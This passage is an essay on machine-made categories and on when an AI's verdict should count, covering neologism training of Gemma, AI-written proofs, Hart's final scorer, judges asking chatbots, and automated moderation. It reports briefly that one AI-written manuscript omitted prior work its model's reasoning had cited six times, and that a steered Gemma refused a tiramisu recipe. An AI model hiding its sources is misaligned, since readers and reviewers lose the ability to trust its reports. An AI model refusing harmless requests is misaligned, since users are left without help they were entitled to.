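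"Lack" may be less alien than that name suggests, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. The experiment is more interesting as a test of Gemma's explanation. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up, but this one passed a check, because the word Gemma gave had some of the same effect on Gemma as the word it was explaining.

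Longer explanations did better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, had Gemini condense the answers into an instruction, and gave Gemma that instruction in place of the word. Across seven words, the instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. The instructions did worst, at 32%, for a word that made Gemma overuse "like". Gemini could see how Gemma wrote as well as how it described the word, so the instructions may not be based only on Gemma's descriptions.

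The researchers chose the categories in these experiments. They decided that one word should mean a short answer, another a flattering answer and another a wrong one, and they had a stronger model write the examples. Gemma had to work out what the examples had in common. It also couldn't use the new words in its own replies, because the researchers had left them out of its output vocabulary.

Two other words come closer to naming a machine's own categories. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and a request for a tiramisu recipe produced a refusal. The difference may be small because Gemma strongly tended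 to give scores of 4 out of 5. In the later paper, one word stood for answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than to a reference answer, a category that people would struggle to identify by reading the answers.

In both cases, a model's responses determined which answers belonged, but the researchers had chosen the question. Similarly, when a magazine asks a critic for the ten best films of the year, the critic picks the films for a category that the magazine chose.

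Models also coin words, which is easier than inventing a category. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a word for answers suited to schoolchildren and asked the model to describe it. The model occasionally produced words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone", which is a familiar category with a new name. The researchers suspect that these words were failed attempts to write the trained word. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, a model given materials to build a word from used the same method of word formation as people in 82% of cases, but it rarely produced the same word.

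### Definitions in AI-written mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for definitions in the strict sense. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, a definition gives an exact condition. For example, a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k. Whether something meets the definition doesn't depend on how people use the word or how typical an example it is.

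An exact condition doesn't always provide a way to find out what meets it. Computer programs that eventually stop form a precisely defined category, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine membership for every program. The proof assistant Lean also can't determine whether a definition is useful or new.

Much of the best-known AI-written mathematics answers questions that people had asked, in terms that people had defined. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the help of a language model. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that the conjecture dates from 1939, so the model helped to find a member of a category that mathematicians had long understood. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and found that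 they build on earlier results in different ways, especially when the proofs are complex. The propositions themselves are about points, lines and circles, which Euclid had already defined.

New definitions are more likely to appear in long proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems, which it sorted into 372 families. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for new objects, constructions and methods. One family contains a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, along with a Lean version of the proof. The proof's central device is a definition.

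The conjecture is about networks of points, some of them joined by lines. Suppose you need at least k colours to give every pair of joined points different colours. According to the conjecture, you can then always delete parts of the network and merge joined points until k points remain, all joined to one another. A counterexample would be a network that needs k colours but can't be reduced to k such points.

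The AI-written proof uses a "hole relation", which holds between two points when they satisfy a certain equation. The proof leaves two points unjoined only if they are related in this way. If three points were all related to one another, the terms in their equations would cancel and leave 0 = 1, so at least two of any three points must be joined by a line.

A similar argument by contradiction applies to a much simpler relation. Every point is given the number 0 or 1, and two points are related if their numbers add up to an odd number. Three points can't all be related to one another. If they were, the three sums would be odd, and so would their total. But the total includes each point's number twice, so it must be even.

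The definition is useful because it ensures that the network needs many colours. Points of the same colour must have no lines between them, so no colour can cover more than two points, and a network of 100 points needs at least 50 colours. The rest of the proof shows that such a network can still lack the large connected group that the conjecture predicts.

The hole relation is a definition in the strict sense, because a model stated a condition for belonging and the proof depends on it. It is less certain that the distinction is new. Xie grades the device as new, meaning that a literature search found no precedent, but the search was not exhaustive and an AI system did the reading and comparing. Xie also found several constructions in other manuscripts that closely resemble earlier work the manuscripts don't cite. In one case, the model's reasoning summary cites the earlier work six times,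 but the finished paper never mentions it.

Lean can't automatically check whether a definition is new. Even for theorems, absence from Mathlib, Lean's main library, is a poor test of novelty. *Beyond Correctness* points out that many trivial theorems are missing because nobody bothered to add them, and many published ones because nobody has translated them into Lean. The same would apply to definitions.

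People can also reuse mathematical tools that models have invented. Xie took a lemma about the size of certain logic circuits from another manuscript in the release and used it to prove a further theorem. The manuscript dealt with circuits three layers deep, and Xie's result covers every fixed depth from three upwards. Xie reused a lemma, but there is no obvious reason why a definition couldn't be reused in the same way. So far the new tools are fairly narrow in scope. Xie found no new foundational theory, the kind that gives mathematicians a different way of thinking about a whole field.

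There is less evidence that models revise definitions for reasons. A model does this when it changes a definition because the proof fails, which probably happens often during a long proof. But a finished manuscript contains only the version that worked. Researchers could look for earlier versions in the reasoning traces that OpenAI released with some of the manuscripts.

Revising a definition to complete one proof is also easier than finding one that will be useful in many proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes a challenge that gave AI systems unpublished research problems, argues that finding good questions and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, but it offers no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can find them.

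### Do all these categories really belong to people?

Someone might object that none of these categories belongs to a machine, because people supplied either the data or the goal. The hole relation came from a model that had learned its mathematics from human writing. In August 2026, Anthropic described a result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and acknowledged that the result drew heavily on research going back to 1973. AlphaZero used no human games, but people gave it the rules of chess and the aim of winning.

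The problem with the argument about data is that it also applies to people. Children learn most of their categories from others, and mathematicians build new definitions out of old ones. Lavoisier learned chemistry from people who believed in phlogiston, then replaced their classification of gases. If making a category from inherited materials meant it belonged to someone else, hardly anyone would have a category of their own.

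Setting a goal isn't the same as defining the categories used to reach it, either. Evolution gave people an interest in avoiding poison, but vets worked out which foods are dangerous for dogs. An employer who asks for a faster way to sort the post hasn't invented the sorting scheme. Unlike evolution, engineers have intentions, but AlphaZero's designers intended it to win and had no opinion about when it should push a pawn in front of its king. In the colour game, too, many different systems would have served the researchers' goal about equally well.

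The objection is right about some cases, which we can identify by asking what would have happened if the people involved had wanted a different category. If Hewitt and colleagues had wanted their word to mean "two sentences", they would have changed the examples and Gemma would have learned that meaning instead. The category was theirs because its boundary depended on their choice. By contrast, a model could write down a hole relation without anyone at OpenAI having one in mind, just as a pupil can find a solution that the teacher who set the problem didn't know.

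Researchers can still influence a category after a machine has formed it. Schut and colleagues kept only the roughly 2% of their candidates that another network could learn and that rarely appeared in human games. AlphaZero may have other categories that matter more to its play but that nobody has extracted, because they don't correspond to a single direction or are too hard to teach.

People and current AI systems also differ in how they inherit categories. A person can stop using an inherited category because they come to think it serves a bad purpose. AlphaZero can't question whether winning is worthwhile, and the networks in the colour game can't change the topic. A language model can criticise the purpose of a definition when asked, and can suggest another. But in the cases described here, people chose the problem, even where a model wrote the definition.

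## When can an AI's verdict settle what belongs to a category?

People can choose a category and let a machine decide what belongs to it. A school might write a marking scheme for essays and have a language model do the grading. If the model fails a good essay, the pupil has failed, at least until a teacher steps in, but the grade doesn't make the essay bad.

A machine can give a verdict as a detector, an official or an arbiter. A detector's verdict is only evidence. If burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, there is still no fire. An official's verdict takes effect even when it is wrong, as a school grade does when the work was marked incorrectly. An arbiter's verdict can't be wrong, because belonging to the category just means having received that verdict. A film is a magazine's "editor's choice" if the editor chose it, even if the film is bad. People easily confuse these roles because in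 each case the machine gives a label and they act on it.

### A scorer with the last word

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how an official whose rulings are final differs from an arbiter whose rulings are correct by definition. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he imagines players who first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, and then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts. But the scorer still has a duty to apply the same scoring rule, so the ruling is a mistake even though nobody can overturn it.

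Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't be right or wrong. A player who states the score in this game can only be predicting what the scorer will say, whereas a player in the ordinary game is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does, though without affecting the result.

Hart accepts that every rule has borderline cases in which the scorer has to choose, and that a game can survive some plainly wrong rulings. But if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players go along with it, the original game has turned into a game of scorer's discretion. Hart doesn't say how often is enough. The same could happen to a written policy if a machine regularly departs from it and nobody objects.

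Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgement and may pick the wrong five, even if nobody reviews the choice. If the lieutenant says to take any five, whichever five the sergeant picks will satisfy the order. Dworkin accused Hart of treating judges in hard cases like a sergeant who may take any five. Shiner replies that a court developing its own earlier decisions has no lieutenant above it who left the choice open. A language model that applies a platform's rules does have someone above it, so which sergeant it resembles depends on its instructions. It can misapply a detailed definition of harassment, whereas almost any choice would follow an instruction to remove whatever it likes.

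### Whose responses count?

Some categories do depend on somebody's verdict. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if what falls under it depends on how certain people would respond in certain conditions. A simple account of "funny" has this form:

a joke is funny if and only if people who understand it would be amused by it in suitable conditions

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. We can ask the same question about gold and jokes. When chemists agree that a ring is gold, they do so because it is gold, but on one view a joke is funny because it amuses people.

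Individual verdicts about response-dependent categories can be wrong. Someone with a toothache may sit through a very funny film without smiling and wrongly conclude that it isn't funny. "Editor's choice" is an extreme case of such a category, because only one person's response counts and the conditions don't matter.

A program that predicts whether people will laugh is a detector, because their laughter determines what belongs to the category. A machine's own responses determine what belongs to a category only if someone defines the category by them, as researchers did when they trained a word on the answers that Google's Gemma rated most highly. Even then, Gemma could rate an answer unusually low, so a single rating would be infallible only if the researchers had defined the category by that rating.

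### When is it reasonable to defer?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that most people who talk about gold can't tell it from a good imitation. Their word "gold" still refers to gold, and not to any gold-coloured metal, because other people know how to test for it. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and it is one source of the social externalism that Butlin applied to chatbots. But Putnam's experts only detect gold, and their verdicts don't make anything gold. If a metal passed every test available in ancient Greece but wasn't gold, the Greeks who called it gold were mistaken.

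Putnam's account explains how people can rely on experts but not which experts deserve it. Deferring to one seems reasonable if four conditions hold:

1. There is something for the expert to get right, apart from the expert's own verdict.
2. The expert gets it right more often than the person who defers, and someone has checked this independently.
3. The expert draws the line for the purpose that the person has in mind.
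4. Someone can find and correct the expert's mistakes.

An AI system could meet all four for gold. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and a program that reads a ring's X-ray spectrum can look for the pattern these atoms produce. A laboratory can check the result by dissolving a sample. A chatbot that sees only a photograph of the ring would do much worse, since gold-plated brass looks the same.

Some diseases are nearly as straightforward. Laboratories can grow the bacteria that cause tuberculosis from a patient's sample, so researchers can check a program that reads chest X-rays against the laboratory result instead of doctors' opinions of the same X-rays. Comparing the program only with those opinions would show how often it agrees with doctors, but not whether it is better than they are.

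Other diagnoses depend on a threshold that people chose. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. That change alone raised the share of American adults counted as having the condition from about a third to nearly half. An AI system might estimate very well how many strokes each threshold would prevent and how many people would take drugs they didn't need. But choosing a threshold also means deciding how much unnecessary treatment is worth accepting to prevent a stroke, and estimating the numbers well gives the system no special authority on that.

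Hate speech is the hardest of these cases. The phrase can refer to a crime, to what a platform forbids or to what people find hateful, so it isn't clear what an expert would have to get right. Researchers usually check a model against human labels, but people disagree about many examples. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) cites research showing that language models differ in their implicit definitions of hate speech. A user who defers to one of them may get a definition made for someone else's purposes, as a dog owner would by relying on a doctor's list of what is poisonous to people.

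A platform can reduce the problem by writing its own definition. The model then has a standard to apply, and moderators can check its verdicts on clear cases. But as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, choosing one meaning for a term doesn't determine exactly where its boundary is. The model still has to decide borderline cases, because the definition contains no answer for it to find.

### Judges who asked chatbots

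American judges often interpret a law or contract by its ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers would take it to mean. Ordinary meaning is therefore roughly response-dependent. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as suggesting that the most useful method might be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, tried asking chatbots.

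The first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, concerned a landscaper who had sunk a trampoline into the ground behind a house. A girl was later injured on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to pay because it didn't consider this "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT answered that it could. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that other prompts have produced the opposite answer.)

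The answer did not affect the result. The court ruled for the insurer because the landscaper had stated in his application that he didn't build recreational or playground equipment, according to the journal Colorado Lawyer (2026). Newsom's proposal, made in a separate opinion, gives models only the role of a detector. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes his suggestion that they might supply "additional datapoints" to use alongside dictionaries and other tools.

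The second case was *United States v. Deleon* (2024), with the court's opinion written by Judge Robin Rosenbaum. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left in about a minute, without touching anyone. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber if someone "was physically restrained". Newsom asked ChatGPT what the phrase ordinarily meant, and it described limiting someone's movement with physical force or a device. Claude gave a similar answer, but its wording changed slightly when he repeated the question, which worried him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each.

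All thirty answers described some physical means of restraint, such as holding, tying or locking up. Newsom came to see the small variations as encouraging, because ordinary people would also give slightly different answers with a common core. But *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares repeated runs of a model to asking the same person several times. The thirty answers, ten from each of three models, are therefore much better evidence of how consistent each model was than of how widely English speakers agree.

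The definitions might not have decided the case anyway, because Newsom asked what the phrase meant, not whether it applied to the cashier. Several of Claude's answers included confining someone to a limited space, and the trial judge had found that the gun kept the cashier where he was standing.

The court upheld the sentence because its earlier decisions treated victims as physically restrained whenever a robber left them no alternative but to comply. In a separate opinion, Rosenbaum and one of the other two judges wrote that without those decisions they would have ruled the other way. They thought the court's reading of the phrase was wrong but applied it because their rules required them to. Hart's distinction explains this, because if "physically restrained" simply meant whatever the court said, the judges could not have thought the court had misread it.

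### Changing the words or the model

A good detector of ordinary meaning should give the same answer if someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" and the same question with "no or yes". A model gave the same verdict every time in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

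The result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the models were small and some had no training in following instructions. Some of the nine wordings would also confuse people, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict for at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the plainest wording predicted what most people thought 83% of the time, after the researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

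The method may also have exaggerated the problem. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "yes" and "no" at the start of its answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* concludes that scoring answers by their probabilities causes much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers have found in language models. (*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) doesn't cover this experiment, and Purushothama and colleagues found their measure more reliable than reading the verdicts off the models' written answers.)

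More recent models seem steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5, on ten pairs of moral questions that differed only in wording. Each family gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and moral questions may differ from legal ones. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that leading models of the time sometimes gave different answers about who should win a hard legal case when asked the identical question again, even with the usual source of randomness turned off.

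Switching to another model can matter more than asking the same one again. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer "yes" half the time, they will agree on half the cases by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied the same rules to Korean support dialogues. Kappa between a model's own repeated verdicts ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Between models from different companies, it averaged 0.71 with the rules in English and 0.55 with the rules in Korean. Asking the models to give reasons first raised these averages to 0.78 and 0.64.

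More detailed rules don't remove the disagreement either. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three leading models the same long set of definitions for moderating conversations with chatbots. Their verdicts still differed 191 times, and a check of some of these cases found that most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different provisions, all of which were in the document. To settle such a case, a person would have to decide how suspicious to be of the user, which the document didn't specify.

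In these cases, the verdict depends partly on which model an organisation buys. That is a serious problem if the verdict is meant as evidence of a fact about the text. It is less serious if the model is acting as an official, since two competent referees may also decide a borderline case differently. People also contradict themselves, as McCloskey and Glucksberg found with olives and curtains. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that only models are so sensitive to the wording of instructions.

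### When the label takes effect

A judge who consults a chatbot still has to give reasons in a written opinion. Elsewhere, the model's answer takes effect more directly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that had to comply with a 2023 law against library books depicting "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review every book. They note that the Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" doesn't show that. If a librarian removes a book because of a mistaken "yes", pupils can't borrow it, but the book still doesn't contain what the law describes.

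Automated moderation works in the same way when a platform removes a post without human review. The ruling is final, at least until an appeal, but it can be wrong by the platform's own definition. In the moderation study, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano often reacted to harmful words and ignored the exceptions in its instructions, so it labelled discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. If the platform never checked such removals, its actual policy would gradually become whatever the model did, which Hart would call a change in the game.

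People sometimes treat a machine as an official when it has no such power. The American tax authority offers an online assistant that asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". According to research cited by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, when the facts don't fit the questions, a taxpayer may rely on the assistant's answer and learn later that the courts disagree, or that the deduction was never allowed. Because the assistant is only a detector, the taxpayer bears the cost of its mistake.

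### Labels that change what they describe

A verdict can also become true by changing what it describes. This can happen with people, because they can learn how they are classified and respond, but not with gold. The philosopher Ian Hacking called it the looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality, a rare diagnosis in the early 1970s that had become common by the late 1980s. Patients and therapists learned what to expect from the diagnosis, and patients came to have more personalities than the earliest cases had. Psychiatrists then revised their description of the condition to match.

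Users who believe that a platform's automated moderation hides posts containing the word "suicide" write "unalive" instead. The platform may then train its model to recognize the new word, and users may invent another. The model's category keeps changing because users are trying to keep their posts out of it.

Loops can also form when people don't know their labels. Suppose a bank's program randomly divides 1,000 equally reliable borrowers into "low risk" and "high risk" groups of 500, and the bank charges the high-risk group more interest. If 10% of borrowers default at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one, 50 people in the low-risk group will default and 75 in the high-risk group. The higher rate would have made the random labels accurate, and a new program trained on these results would find that they predicted defaults.

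This doesn't make the program an arbiter by definition, because "high risk" still means likely to default, and the first program had no grounds for the label. But the example shows that a later check can make a bad detector look good if people have already acted on its verdicts. To find out whether the program had detected anything, the bank would have to offer some borrowers from both groups the same rate.

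In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter describes groups that exist only because an algorithm sorts people into them. She observes that advertisers and lenders may treat people differently because they own a dog, or because of patterns in their clicks and web traffic that nobody has a word for. Laws against discrimination mostly protect groups that people recognise, such as those defined by sex or ethnic origin. People in an unnamed algorithmic group usually don't know it exists, so they can't try to leave it or organise with its other members. Wachter argues that the law should protect such groups too.

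These are the groups for which a machine comes closest to deciding who belongs by definition. If "segment 4,107" just means the people whom a company's program assigns to it, the program can't assign anyone wrongly. But the company can still be wrong about the segment, for instance by wrongly assuming that its members are likely to miss payments. The program can also make mistakes if the definition changes slightly. If the segment means the people whose data lie closest to a certain centre, as in k-means clustering, a software fault could put someone in the wrong segment. A person who wants to challenge a decision should therefore ask both whether the label was correct and what the company inferred from it.

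### Should a machine have the last word?

Consistency is perhaps the best argument for letting a machine make the final decision. Posner and Saran gave AI models an experiment in which 61 American federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. In some versions, the judges had to use the law of the state where the accident happened, and in others, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The judges chose the correct law 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well.

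A cap on damages partly explains the judges' results. One of the two states limited compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, although the victim's losses came to $750,000. Applying the cap was legally correct in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that some of them were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. They also doubt that every departure was an error, because the "most significant relationship" standard leaves room for judgement. The simpler rule of using the law of the place of the accident leaves less room, but the judges still often departed from it in one version of the case.

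The experiment is good evidence that the best models can apply a fairly clear rule very reliably, but weaker evidence about cases the rule doesn't settle, where leading models still disagree. Consistency can also hide a mistake. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right every time under one rule and wrong every time under the other. A group of judges who make different mistakes might at least notice that they disagree.

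Nobody could hire enough people to review every post on a large platform. That is a good reason to use machines, but not to make their verdicts final, because people could still review the appeals. Suppose a model reviews 10 million posts a day and wrongly removes 1 in 1,000. If all 10,000 affected users appeal and each appeal takes a person five minutes, the appeals would take about 833 hours a day, enough work for roughly 104 people working eight hours each. Unjustified appeals would add to this, but a large company could probably afford it.

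A machine's expertise is a good reason to defer to it on what counts as gold or tuberculosis, where someone can check its record. Expertise is a much weaker reason when a category's boundary depends on what people value. A model might be able to state every argument for each possible boundary and still have no right to choose one for everyone else.

One objection to making a machine the arbiter of its own category is that doing so is circular. A model told to flag whatever it would flag has no instruction to follow, so even a machine whose verdicts are final needs a standard from somewhere else. Circularity also arises, less obviously, when researchers treat a model's labels as the truth in a dataset, because a second model can then score well by copying the first one's mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by keeping some examples that people have labelled independently. Circularity is harder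 to avoid if people start to use a word as chatbots do, because the chatbots' own influence could then make their verdicts on its ordinary meaning correct. Dictionaries have long had some of this influence too, though they don't answer questions about particular cases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues are most concerned about losing the chance to argue over what a word should cover. They describe a study in which several models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that guides the training of Anthropic's models. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. Unanimous agreement wouldn't have reassured Gur-Arieh and colleagues, because it could make a contested choice look like a fact.

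Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions also settle contested questions, and often have to, but point out that a court gives reasons under a judge's name and that other courts can reject them. A model's answer usually comes without such a procedure. This argument concerns how people use models, and they could use them differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal to have a model apply several differently worded versions of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy. The model's instability thus helps them see where the policy is unclear, and they may find that they need to change it.

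People can also agree to let a machine's verdict define a category. Two friends playing a word game might decide that a word counts if a chatbot accepts it. The chatbot then can't be wrong about which words count, and the friends can change the rule if they dislike the results. But when a bank's program rejects a loan applicant as high risk, the applicant usually hasn't agreed to such a rule and can't change it. The applicant needs to be able to argue that the program made a mistake, which is possible only if "high risk" means something other than "labeled high risk by the program".
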